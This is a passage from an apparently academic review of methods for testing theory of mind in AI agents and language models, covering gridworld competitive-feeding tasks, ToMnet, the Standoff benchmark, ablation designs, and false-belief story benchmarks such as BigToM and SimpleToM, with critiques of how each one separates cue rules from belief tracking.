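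A gridworld version could use coloured panels. In each episode, the agent walks behind two panels in new colours and finds that only one blocks its view. A competitor then stands behind one of them while the experimenter hides the food. The colours have to change every episode, or the agent could learn over many episodes that food is safe when the competitor is behind the red panel.

If training includes competitors behind panels of any colour, reward can also teach the agent a direct rule, "the panel that blocked me makes the food safe". To prevent this, a clean test would have the agent use panels only when exploring alone and meet competitors only near ordinary walls, until the test put a competitor behind a panel for the first time.

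### ToMnet and predicting what others will do

ToMnet, an earlier neural network, dealt with new observers and false beliefs by predicting the observers' behaviour (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018, *Machine Theory of Mind*). It has three parts. The first turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its habits. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third combines both with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the object it will pick up, and where it will go. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet by supervised learning.

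The observers in this case were the agents that ToMnet watched. Each had to step on a star before collecting its favourite object, and could see only a 5 × 5 window around itself. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly change places. If this happened outside the window, the agent carried on, often heading to where its favourite object had been.

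Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others. For a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne task, they made an agent pass its favourite object and then walk to a star at varying distances. A swap within two cells made the agent much less likely to turn back, while a swap farther away had no effect on its next move. ToMnet predicted both results, even though its input included the whole grid and therefore every swap. However, it also predicted that swaps somewhat out of the agent's view would have some effect, when in fact they had none. A ToMnet trained without any swaps showed much the same pattern.

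This last result is a transfer to a new state of knowledge, but the test doesn't separate what an agent saw from how far away it was. The agents saw a square window, so distance alone determined whether they saw a swap. A network that had learned "distant changes don't affect the next move" would produce the same curves, including the soft boundary. Training without swaps would also teach much of this rule, because distant objects that an agent has never seen don't affect what it does next. A wall blocking the agent's view of a nearby swap would have separated distance from sight.

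In another experiment, ToMnet observed agents with fields of view ranging from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had to infer from their past behaviour how far each could see. It easily distinguished the most short-sighted agents but barely distinguished 7 × 7 from 9 × 9. The test agents were new to it, but it had trained on others with the same fields of view. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They acknowledge that this training requires access to other agents' beliefs, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

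ToMnet also did not have to make any decisions of its own. Rabinowitz and colleagues named two further steps: limiting what ToMnet itself can see and placing it inside an agent that acts among others. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) write in *Standoff*, a later benchmark, that ToMnet's method works only when the test situations resemble those in training.

### A recent predictor with held-out false beliefs

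In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) varied the beliefs of simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. All the destinations are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed and avoid them. The researchers' network estimates what a pedestrian wants and believes, and predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. The researchers trained it on 15 pedestrians with eight patterns of belief and kept two more complicated patterns for the test.

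When the patterns of belief were new, the network identified the right destination after a complete walk in 51.87% of cases for familiar pedestrians and 55.90% for new ones. With familiar patterns, it scored 55.56% and 56.88%, respectively. A network that received only the current path scored 42.50% and 43.82% on the new patterns.

The small drop suggests good transfer, but it doesn't show that the estimated beliefs were responsible for it. When Doering and colleagues trained a version without the part that estimates beliefs, accuracy on the familiar patterns changed by no more than one percentage point. Information about what the pedestrians wanted and where they were heading was apparently enough for most predictions. The same comparison would be more informative on the new patterns, because the pedestrians' beliefs changed there.

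### Penn and Povinelli's three stages

Penn and Povinelli's systematic version of competitive feeding requires the subject to act and controls what the subject learns before the test. As Michelson and colleagues describe it, an experimenter places food of two sizes in two of several buckets. In Stage 1, the subject is alone and learns to go for the food. In Stage 2, it meets a dominant competitor that knows where the food is and goes for the larger portion, so the subject must learn to take the smaller one. Only subjects that pass both stages go on to Stage 3, which has at least eight scenarios with different events and states of knowledge.

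At the end of Stage 2, the subject can perform perfectly by taking the smaller portion if a competitor is present and the larger one if not. This simple rule fails in Stage 3. In one scenario, the dominant competitor sees only the small portion go into a bucket and heads for it, so the subject should take the large one. Other scenarios come in matched pairs that differ only in what the competitor knows. For example, the experimenter removes food once with the competitor informed and once with it uninformed.

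### Standoff's 47,040 trials

In their 2024 study, Michelson and colleagues turned this design into a large set of trials on an 8 × 8 grid. The *player*, the learning agent, stands opposite an opponent with five boxes between them. A large and a small treat go into boxes one after the other, and either may later move or the two may swap places. Each treat is visible only briefly. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view, and the player can see when it does. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same one.

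The opponent goes to the best treat it knows about, at the place where it believes that treat to be. If it knows of no treats, it goes to the nearest box. Write b for the box it chooses and v(i) for the value of what is really in box i. The player's best choice is then

a* = argmax v(i) over all boxes i ≠ b,

which is the most valuable box the opponent isn't going to.

The table shows two trials in which the treats end up in the same boxes. The second is based on an example that Michelson and colleagues call challenging.

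| Event | Large treat | Small treat | Opponent's belief, trial 1 | Opponent's belief, trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large treat goes into box 2, visible to the opponent only in trial 1 | box 2 | none yet | large in 2 | none |
| The small treat goes into box 4, in full view | box 2 | box 4 | large in 2, small in 4 | small in 4 |
| Behind the wall, the treats swap | box 4 | box 2 | large in 2, small in 4 | small in 4 |
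| Opponent's choice | | | box 2 | box 4 |
| Player's best choice | | | **box 4, large treat** | **box 2, small treat** |

In trial 1, the opponent watches both treats go into their boxes but misses the swap. It still believes the large treat is in box 2 and goes there, so the player can safely take the large treat from box 4. In trial 2, the opponent doesn't know a large treat exists. It goes to box 4 for the small treat and gets the large one by accident, so the player should take the small treat from box 2.

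The rule learned in Stage 2, to take the small treat if an opponent is present, fails in trial 1. A rule to take the large treat whenever the opponent did not see the last move fails in trial 2. The player has to work out where the opponent will go, unlike the chimpanzees that competed for one piece of food.

An agent could still succeed in Standoff by recording where the opponent last saw each treat, because all the false beliefs in the task are about location. Philosophers and psychologists who study "minimal" mind reading, whom Kano and colleagues discuss, call this registering and distinguish it from attributing full beliefs. Registering handles beliefs about where a thing is, but not about what it is.

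Michelson and colleagues combined these events systematically. They obtained 296 orderings of events, which grew to 47,040 trials once they varied the timing and the boxes. They then sorted the trials by what the opponent knew. It could have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which gives nine combinations. Each came with an opponent present or absent, making 18 regimes. (In trials without an opponent, the label refers to what one would have known.)

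### What the Standoff networks learned

The researchers used supervised learning to train a convolutional LSTM, which processes the grid as an image. The network received the events up to the moment of release and learned to identify the correct box out of five. It never moved through the grid or earned a reward, so the results don't show what an agent would learn through reinforcement learning. Every result is an average over three networks with different random starting points.

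All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy on the regimes they were trained on. This included networks trained on every regime, with and without an opponent. So the architecture could handle the task without a special part for representing beliefs.

Transfer was much worse. One training set, modelled on Penn and Povinelli's Stages 1 and 2, contained every kind of trial without an opponent, plus trials where the opponent knew where both treats were. Networks trained on it did not generalise well to any regime with an uninformed or misinformed opponent. More generally, networks were nearly perfect on new regimes where the correct treat was usually the same size as in training, and did badly on others. A rule like "take the small treat if an opponent is present" would produce this pattern.

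The hardest regime to transfer to was the one containing trial 2, in which the opponent doesn't know about the large treat and has a false belief about the small one. In 34.5% of these trials, the opponent would reach the large treat by accident, so a network that always took the large treat would be right in only 65.5%.

### When failure to transfer misleads

Michelson and colleagues conclude that their networks tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns". The errors support this, but they don't establish that the networks lacked any representation of what the opponent knew. In the set that imitated Stages 1 and 2, every opponent present knew where the large treat was, so "take the small treat if an opponent is present" and "take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is" led to the same choice in every trial. The network also never saw where the opponent went, so it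 had no evidence that the opponent's choice depended on what the opponent had seen. Even if the network had encoded the opponent's knowledge, training would not have taught it to use that information.

A chimpanzee reaches Stage 3 after years of competing with others whose knowledge varied, so it can apply what it already knows. A network that started from random weights has only its training in Stages 1 and 2, which never revealed the relation it needs for Stage 3, so it has to guess.

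Some failures had nothing to do with the opponent's knowledge. Michelson and colleagues also trained networks on single regimes without an opponent, where the player should always take the large treat. Most of these networks did badly on other regimes without an opponent, probably because the series of movements was unfamiliar. Failures with an opponent present could have the same cause when training covers a single regime. This explanation doesn't work for the training set imitating Stages 1 and 2, because it included every ordering of events without an opponent.

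Another, more varied training set included opponents that knew about both treats, were wrong about both or knew about neither. Presence alone no longer determined the answer, yet networks trained on this set also struggled with the regime that contains trial 2. This is stronger evidence against a general computation of belief. However, the opponent's knowledge of one treat always matched its knowledge of the other, so the networks had little need to learn to track the two separately.

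### When success after broad training misleads

Reaching 97% accuracy after training on the whole set does not show that a network computes beliefs in any general way. Each network trained on 5,000 batches of 256 examples, or 1.28 million in all, which for the whole set is about 27 passes through all 47,040 trials. The network could have stored many local rules, each covering a group of similar trials.

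Training an agent on a wide range of situations makes it more likely to learn a reusable model of the observer, because the benefit of using one shared variable grows with the number of situations. But such a model is then harder to demonstrate, because fewer of the remaining situations differ enough from training to reveal it.

Experimenters could partly avoid this by increasing coverage step by step. With nine states of knowledge, they could train networks on two, then four, then six, and test each network on the rest. Networks that learn a collection of local rules should improve only on states close to those in training. If a network learns a general computation, performance should jump, and the network should also handle states unlike any it has met. Experimenters could also train on all nine states but withhold one kind of evidence, for example by always blocking the opponent's view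 with a wall and then testing with an opponent that turns away. The network would first have to learn how turning away affects sight, perhaps from its own view in trials without an opponent. If it still failed, experimenters could look for the missing step inside the network, and a later, modular version of Standoff lets them replace the parts one at a time.

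## Removing or replacing parts of the agent and its input

An experimenter can hide an input such as the observer's orientation, remove a capacity such as memory, or replace a component inside the agent. Any of these changes may make a successful agent fail, but the failure helps explain how the agent worked only if a single-cue rule, a task-specific computation and a reusable observer model would fail in different ways.

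### Hiding the observer's orientation

Suppose an agent always makes the right choice about the food in a grid without obstacles, where the observer sees the food half the time. The experimenter replaces the observer's direction with one from a randomly chosen scene, and the agent's score falls to 50%. This drop shows that the agent relied on the observer's direction, but not necessarily that it tracked what the observer sees.

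An agent with the facing rule would also fall to 50%, because the direction it follows is now unrelated to the real observer. Labash and colleagues point out that computing line of sight requires the direction as well as the two positions, so an agent that does this would also have to guess. An agent with a reusable observer model would set its variable from the same false evidence, so all three agents would lose 50 points.

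The size of the drop depends mostly on the test. If the observer sees the food in a fraction p of the scenes, and the agent judges "seen" equally often but at random, it is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.8, this is 68%. If the experimenter instead removes the direction and retrains the agent, the agent can learn to leave the food every time and score 80%. Neither number depends on how the original agent used the direction.

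Hiding an input is more informative when the score stays the same. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a task in which vision-language models, which take both images and text, direct or misdirect another player with movements, gaze and facial expressions. Replacing the scene with a blank image had little effect on the main score for two of the models. One of them gave better directional signals without the picture when it was supposed to cooperate. These two models probably did not choose their signals based on what they could see of the other player.

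The experimenter can also hide the orientation while leaving other evidence in place. Suppose that in 60% of scenes a third party tells the agent whether the observer has seen the food. With the orientation blanked out, an agent that relies only on the facing rule still scores 50%. An agent that also uses the third party's report scores 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, if blanking the input doesn't otherwise impair it. A score of 80% would rule out an agent that uses only the facing rule, but the agent could still be combining the two kinds of evidence within a single decision.

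### Removing memory

An agent needs memory when the observer's knowledge depends on past events. In the chimpanzee experiments with one piece of food, the dominant's door was shut at the moment of choice in every condition. An agent in the same situation that cannot remember the hiding has no basis for its choice, whether it remembered what the dominant knew or only whether a door had been open before its memory was removed.

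Erasing the agent's memory after the food is hidden would make it forget where the food is, as well as anything it remembered about the observer. To separate these effects, an experimenter could erase the memory and then show the agent the food's location again. If the agent now finds the food when alone but competes badly, it has lost something specific to the observer, though this could still be a remembered cue rather than a representation of what the observer knows.

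Removing the agent's memory is a good check on the test itself. If an agent without memory still does well on a task that is supposed to depend on the past, its current input must contain a cue to the answer.

### Giving agents the true knowledge of others

An experimenter can also supply the information that an observer model would provide and measure how much the agent's performance improves. Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) did this with reinforcement learning agents in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. They earn reward by hearing new pieces and by telling other agents something new to them. Each agent sees the whole grid but hears only agents in neighbouring cells, so it can see that two others have met without knowing what they said.

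An agent that has collected every piece can go to its recharge base for a large reward, after which it forgets what it learned from others. The others have to keep track of this as well.

The simplest agents had no memory. A second group had a recurrent network like the LSTM in Labash and colleagues' agents. A third group kept a table K, written into the program by hand, in which K_ij is 1 if the agent believes that agent j knows piece i. The program updates the table every turn:

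K_ij(t) = (F_ij or S_ij or K_ij(t − 1)) and not (B_j and E_j).

F_ij is 1 if j started the game with piece i, and S_ij is 1 if j has just heard it. B_j means that j is on its base, and E_j means that j has every piece. S is the difficult term because some conversations happen out of earshot. A conservative version assumes that the two agents shared no pieces in those conversations. A greedy version assumes that each speaker shared the piece that the fewest nearby agents knew, since that earns the most. An *oracle* agent received the true table.

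The oracle earned 127% more than the agent without memory, averaged over 12 combinations of grid size, number of agents and amount of information. The best hand-built version in each combination earned 42% more on average than the plain recurrent network.

Sclar and colleagues also report that adding recurrence raised rewards by about 60%. The rewards in their paper give that figure only when the comparison uses the best agent with memory in each combination, including agents with hand-built tables. The plain recurrent network gained about 17% on average, and it earned less than the agent without memory in four of the 12 combinations. Most of the benefit therefore came from the hand-built tables, which told the agents what to remember.

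The oracle's table also contains the agent's own column, which shows an agent without memory which pieces it has heard. The oracle's advantage therefore doesn't isolate the value of knowing what others know. A fairer comparison would give one agent only its own column and another the whole table.

The oracle's score is also not an upper limit. With three agents, six pieces and the larger grid, the oracle scored 40 points, while the greedy agent, which worked from guesses, scored 61. When there were more pieces than agents, the oracle was beaten by 92% on average by a fixed routine in which the agents met in the middle and cycled through the pieces they knew. The oracle also failed completely in a small test that required it to walk towards one agent or another depending on what it already knew. It had the information but had not learned to act on it there. An agent's poor score is therefore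 weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of the observer.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) uses a better-matched control for language models that exchange private information. One version of the model keeps notes on what each of the other agents knows, doesn't know and wants, while the control version keeps notes on its own next actions, obstacles and conversation strategy. Both sets of notes have the same length limit and update schedule, and both versions keep the same record of what they have shared. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the notes about others rather than from note-taking in general.

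### A Standoff agent made of separate parts

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025) built a player for Standoff, the competitive feeding game, from separate parts to find out which steps of an observer model are necessary and which are hard to learn. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* outlines the player, and *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* describes the experiments.

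The player receives a five-step video of a 7 × 7 grid and picks one of five boxes. It has one chain of parts for itself and a parallel chain for the opponent:

1. Perception parts find the treats at each step, detect whether an opponent is present, and judge whether a barrier is blocking the opponent's view.
2. A belief part combines these into the place where the opponent last saw each treat.
3. A decision part predicts which box the opponent will choose.
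4. The player's own decision part takes this prediction and the player's own belief, and selects the best treat that the opponent isn't going for.

The belief part gives an observation at step t a weight of e^(2t), so each step counts about 7.4 times as much as the one before. All the earlier sightings together have at most 16% of the weight of the latest one.

In the earlier trial where the opponent misses a swap that moves the large treat from box 2 to box 4, the view part marks the swap as unseen, the belief part leaves the large treat in box 2, and the decision part sends the opponent there. The player can then take the large treat.

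Michelson and colleagues sorted the trials into four sets. *Solo* trials have no opponent. In *Informed* trials, the opponent knows where both treats are. In *ToM-Simple* trials, the opponent knows about only the small treat or neither treat, and it sees no swaps. *ToM-Complex* contains all other trials, including every trial in which the opponent has a false belief. When every part of the agent used hand-written rules, the player was right in 100% of trials in each set.

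They then replaced one part at a time with a random output. Randomising the player's own decision part reduced its score to 20%, which is chance for five boxes. Randomising the part that finds treats or the part that forms the player's own beliefs lowered the score almost as much. When they randomised the opponent's view, belief or decision, the player still scored perfectly in Solo, where those parts don't matter, but failed in the other sets.

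A random judgement of the opponent's view reduced performance on ToM-Complex more than any other change to the opponent's chain. If the random judgement marks the swap in the example as seen, the player expects the opponent to go to box 4 and goes for the small treat in box 2, where the misinformed opponent is heading.

Most of these failures were inevitable by design, because each part depends on the output of the one before and a random output early in the chain spoils the prediction. Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible solutions. The randomised versions show that this solution needs all its parts, but an agent could choose the right box without those parts, for instance by storing answers to groups of similar trials.

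Removing a part can also stop the rest of a system from running. *MindHelper* (2026) describes an assistant that watches people and intervenes when they need help, using a table of what each person believes. Without the table, one of its scores fell from 67.81% to 61.39% and another from 14.36% to zero. But the system without the table also never started the component that generates actions in 76.09% of the cases that called for action. Some of the loss may have come from this failure rather than from worse judgements about people's beliefs.

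### Learning one part at a time

In the next experiment, Michelson and colleagues replaced the random outputs with small neural networks. They kept the hand-written rules in the other parts and trained each network only on whether the player finally chose the right box, so the network that judged the opponent's view never received the correct answer about what the opponent could see. They also trained versions in which networks replaced several parts at once.

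The smallest training set contained only Solo trials, and larger sets added the Informed trials and then ToM-Simple. Each network was trained on about 4.1 million examples, drawn repeatedly from its set. The part that finds treats for the player learned this from Solo trials alone and worked on every trial type. The part that forms the opponent's beliefs worked on ToM-Complex after training that included ToM-Simple. But when a network learned from the simpler sets to judge the opponent's view, the player scored only 40 to 52% on ToM-Complex.

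This is well above the 20% expected from picking a box at random, but no better than guessing between the two boxes with treats. The best choice is always one of those two, and the player's own parts still provided their locations. The learned part contributed almost nothing on the trials that depended most on the opponent's view.

The training sets probably explain much of this. In Solo, the judgement has no effect on the answer. In Informed, a network can always report that the opponent sees everything and still be right about the opponent's choice every time. ToM-Simple includes opponents that never saw a treat, but none that saw a treat and then missed it being moved. Training therefore did little to teach the network exactly when a barrier hides an event, even though a single linear layer was enough to read this from the input.

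Training itself may also have been a problem. When it included all four sets, all but one of the learned parts exceeded 98% accuracy. The exception, which the paper labels "perception-op", is apparently the part that judges the opponent's view. If so, it transferred poorly partly because it is hard to learn from the final choice at all.

Michelson and colleagues trained each version 20 times and reported the three runs with the lowest error on held-back examples from the training set. This selection is legitimate because it did not use the test sets, and it suits their aim of finding out what the networks can learn. But it does not show how often an ordinary run succeeds, and it may make the results look more stable than they are.

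### Using the same parts for self and opponent

Simulation theory in psychology holds that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's place. If so, an agent that has learned how its own observations lead to beliefs should be able to use the same process to infer an opponent's beliefs. Michelson and colleagues tested this by giving corresponding parts of the two chains the same learned parameters. In one version both chains contributed to learning, and in another only the player's own did.

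Neither version reliably helped with new kinds of trials. Sharing did not help in the parts for finding treats and forming beliefs, and it helped only marginally in the decision parts.

The player always sees everything, so its own experience never includes a missed event. To address this, the researchers hid random steps from the player during training, gradually raising the proportion to 50%, and had it combine five partly hidden versions of each trial. This improved the shared part that finds treats but did not consistently help the other parts, and sometimes made the training trials harder to learn.

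These results count against the idea that the right structure is enough. The player had separate parts for the opponent's view, belief and choice from the start, but training often failed to make them work in new situations. The networks were small and learned from correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning, so other designs might do better.

The study identifies what this task requires and which parts are hard to learn. It can't show what was learned by undivided networks, such as the earlier Standoff networks that did well after training on every kind of trial. An undivided network has no labelled part for the opponent's view, so researchers would have to find the relevant activations before changing them.

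### Fitting models with and without an observer to behaviour

Researchers can't replace a component of an animal's mind, but they can write programs with different components and see which one behaves most like the animal. In *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind*, Horschler, Berke and colleagues (2023) built seven models of how primates might work out what others know from what they see, and compared them with the results of classic experiments.

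The most human-like models correctly predicted the direction of every effect, but made the effects implausibly strong. Models of intermediate complexity fitted better. A human-like model could also fit if the animals relied on it in only about a third of trials. An animal that took the hidden food whenever it used the model, and chose at random otherwise, would take the hidden food in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67% of trials. A simpler representation used in every trial could produce the same percentage.

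*Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*, a related conference paper, reports that several models that represent others' mental states in some way could explain the primates' choices, and that simpler models without such representations could not. This is evidence against the simple models tested, but it doesn't rule out a longer list of cue rules, which is what Penn and Povinelli would propose.

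### Tracking knowledge without tracking belief

An agent with limited resources might represent what an observer knows but not the content of its false beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025; revised 2026) worked out when this is the best strategy in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*. In their task, a predictor has to say which of N boxes an observer will search for an item. (The paper calls the predictor the "observer" and the other party the "actor".)

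The item first goes into box B, and the observer sees this if A = 1. If D = 1, the item then moves, unseen by the observer, to a randomly chosen box, which may be the same one. S is its final location, which the predictor already knows. From A, D and B, the predictor forms a compressed representation Z and uses it together with S to predict the observer's choice Y. The best encoding is the one that maximises

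I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(A, D, B; Z) ≤ C,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Z should add as much as possible to what S already reveals about the observer's choice, while carrying no more than C units of information about the events.

In their main example, there are three boxes, the observer sees the placement 20% of the time, and the item is later moved 5% of the time. Two-thirds of those moves are to a different box, so the observer has a false belief in 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.7%, of cases. With little capacity, the best predictor encodes whether the observer knows where the item is, gets the location from S, and hardly encodes B at all.

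| What happened | Knowledge tracker predicts | Belief tracker predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Observer saw the placement, and nothing moved | the item's box | the item's box |
| Observer missed the placement | any box | any box |
| Item moved unseen to another box | any box | the original box |
| Item left its box unseen and came back | any box | the original box |

The table simplifies the strategies, which are less clear-cut in the simulations. Quillien and Taylor-Davies point out that chimpanzees and rhesus macaques have trouble with the last case, although the observer's belief is true. Belief tracking became worthwhile with more capacity, or when observers often held false beliefs. Knowledge tracking did not emerge when the predictor was penalized separately for representing the item's location.

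A knowledge tracker that uses the same variable in many decisions fits the definition of a reusable observer model, even though it fails the Sally-Anne task. It would also pass the misinformed condition with one piece of food, but in Standoff it would often fail when the opponent has a false belief.

These strategies are optimal under an assumed penalty, and a trained network may not find them. An experimenter could test the idea by training networks with progressively smaller memory layers. If the account applies, the networks should get worse at making predictions about misinformed observers before they get worse at distinguishing informed observers from uninformed ones. The case in which the item comes back would be less useful for ruling out cues, because a rule based only on whether the observer could see the final placement would also classify that observer as ignorant.

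## Varying what a character knows in tests of language models

Tracking only whether an observer knows where an item is isn't enough to predict where a misinformed observer will look for it. Experimenters test language models on this prediction with stories about false beliefs. Each story has a *true-belief* version, in which the character sees a change, and an otherwise identical *false-belief* version, in which she misses it. A model that takes her knowledge into account should answer the two versions differently.

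### The oat milk story

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, used this method for BigToM, a set of 5,000 test items. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the next sentence, Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The model then answers one of three kinds of question, each with two possible answers:

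- A forward belief question asks what Noor believes is in the pitcher. The correct answer is almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't.
- A forward action question asks what Noor will do. If she saw the swap, she should start again with oat milk. Otherwise, she should go ahead with the milk in the pitcher.
- For a backward belief question, the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap and describes what she does next. If she goes ahead, she probably believes the pitcher still holds oat milk.

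A model that reasons through Noor's belief would answer the action question by computing

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(belief | percept) × P(action | belief, desire),

where the sum runs over her possible beliefs. A rule that goes straight from "saw the swap" to "starts again" would give the same answers, as Penn and Povinelli would point out.

Backward questions are harder because the evidence is less certain. Suppose Noor sees half of all such swaps and still uses the wrong milk a fifth of the time when she sees one. If she uses the wrong milk, the probability that she missed the swap is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. People find these questions hard too. Gandhi and colleagues' human participants answered 82% of true-belief items and 72% of false-belief items correctly.

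### Why both versions count

A model that ignores the swap and always answers "oat milk" gets every false-belief item right. It also gets every true-belief item wrong.

| How the model answers | False belief | True belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original state | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the current state | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| "Sees" means current state, "does not see" means original state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

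For this reason, Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief item only if the model also passed the true-belief version. GPT-4, the strongest of the models they tested, had these scores when it received no worked example and the story did not state Noor's initial belief:

| Question | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
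| Forward action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Backward belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |

In the last row, GPT-4's average accuracy of about 70% does not show how often the character's actions made no difference to its answer. GPT-4 got both versions right in 40% of stories and both wrong in only 1 − 0.86 − 0.53 + 0.40 = 1%, so it got exactly one right in the other 59%. Because the correct answers to the two versions are opposites, GPT-4 must have given the same answer twice in those stories, attributing the same belief to the character whatever she did.

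One worked example raised GPT-4's paired score from 79% to 98% on forward action, but only from 40% to 53% on backward belief. The other models generally scored far below chance on backward questions. Many also did poorly on forward belief, especially when the story stated the character's initial belief. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that these models answered with the belief they had just read.

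GPT-4 both wrote the sentences for the stories and answered the questions, which might have given it an advantage. To check this, the researchers had Claude 2 write another set, and GPT-4 scored about as well on that.

### Stories that say who saw what

The last rule in the first table passes every test. In the true-belief version, the text says that Noor "sees" the swap, so a model can succeed by matching that word. In the notation used earlier, the word is a cue c(o) that equals K(o) in both versions of every story, so pairing the versions cannot show whether a model tracks c(o) or K(o).

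BigToM has a control for the simplest form of this rule, which is to respond only to the word "sees". In some versions, a musician starts playing and the coworker doesn't swap the milk. Noor should then believe the pitcher holds oat milk whether or not she notices the musician, so a model using the simplest rule would get this wrong. A model that checks for both a swap and the word "sees" would still get everything right.

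An experimenter could also detect that rule by writing stories in which the word doesn't match what the character knows. For example, Noor might see her coworker at the counter while a coffee machine hides the pitcher from her. This story corresponds to scene B in the earlier worked example. The explicit wording also matters for the probes researchers have trained on BigToM stories, since a probe may detect the verb rather than the belief.

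### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Michal Kosinski started the argument about language models in early 2023 with a preprint in which a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks, which he compared with the performance of nine-year-old children. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 tasks and much stricter scoring. Each task had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed copies of all four, and a model had to pass all eight to solve the task. The same version of GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

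Stricter scoring alone can lower a score a lot. A model that gets each story right 93% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only about 56% of the time (0.93⁸). The remaining drop suggests that GPT-3.5 had relied on something the controls removed, although the tasks had also changed.

Tomer Ullman replied to the preprint in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the preprint's stories, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and, because she cannot see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. His changes show that the earlier successes were fragile, but he made too few to measure how often models fail.

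Gandhi and colleagues object to counting errors about transparent containers against a model. They argue that a model that misjudges what a character can see may still correctly infer what someone believes from what she sees. They report that GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when the test stated that the character could see through the object. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning about belief, but competitive feeding experiments vary what an observer can see, and the chimpanzees took the transparent barrier into account without being told that the observer could see through it.

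In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. Llama 2 seemed to beat people at recognising a faux pas, but this advantage turned out to be illusory when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. The model apparently tended to treat speakers as ignorant regardless of that likelihood.

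### Contamination by published tests

The Sally-Anne task has appeared in textbooks and papers for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes it many times, along with the answer. Researchers call this *contamination*. In a survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen lists it among the problems of theory-of-mind benchmarks and notes that most of these benchmarks consist only of questions about stories.

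Contamination usually raises scores, but it can also cause failures when an experimenter alters a famous story, because the model may give the familiar answer to the altered version. This could explain the model's failure on the transparent bag story. If so, the model followed the wording of a known story, and its failure does not show how it would treat a transparent bag in a setting it had never read about.

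Newly generated stories avoid exact repetition of training text, but a model could still answer from a cue that every story shares. Once the stories are published, later models may also train on them. BigToM has been public since 2023, so a high score from a later model is weaker evidence than GPT-4's score was at the time.

### Knowing what a character knows and predicting what she does

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) removed words such as "sees" and "notices". Each story has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The reader has to supply the fact that nobody can see into a closed can. The model answers three questions:

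1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Language models wrote 3,600 stories for ten kinds of everyday situation. The researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. They eventually tested 21 models, up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Random guessing would be right half the time on each question.

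| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what a character knows but often fail to use that inference. GPT-4o made this mistake with another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. The neighbour has no way of knowing about the snake, but GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it still wrote that the snake would worry the neighbour.

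The awareness scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because SimpleToM has no true-belief versions. The right answer to the awareness question is always "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, may have done something like this. It scored 91.8%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model from the same family, scored 62.1%.

Gu and colleagues chose false beliefs because a true-belief item cannot show whether a model answered from the facts or from the character's knowledge. This is true of a single item, but pairing a version where the mould is hidden with one where it shows through a clear bag would show which the model used. It would also reveal a habit of answering "no".

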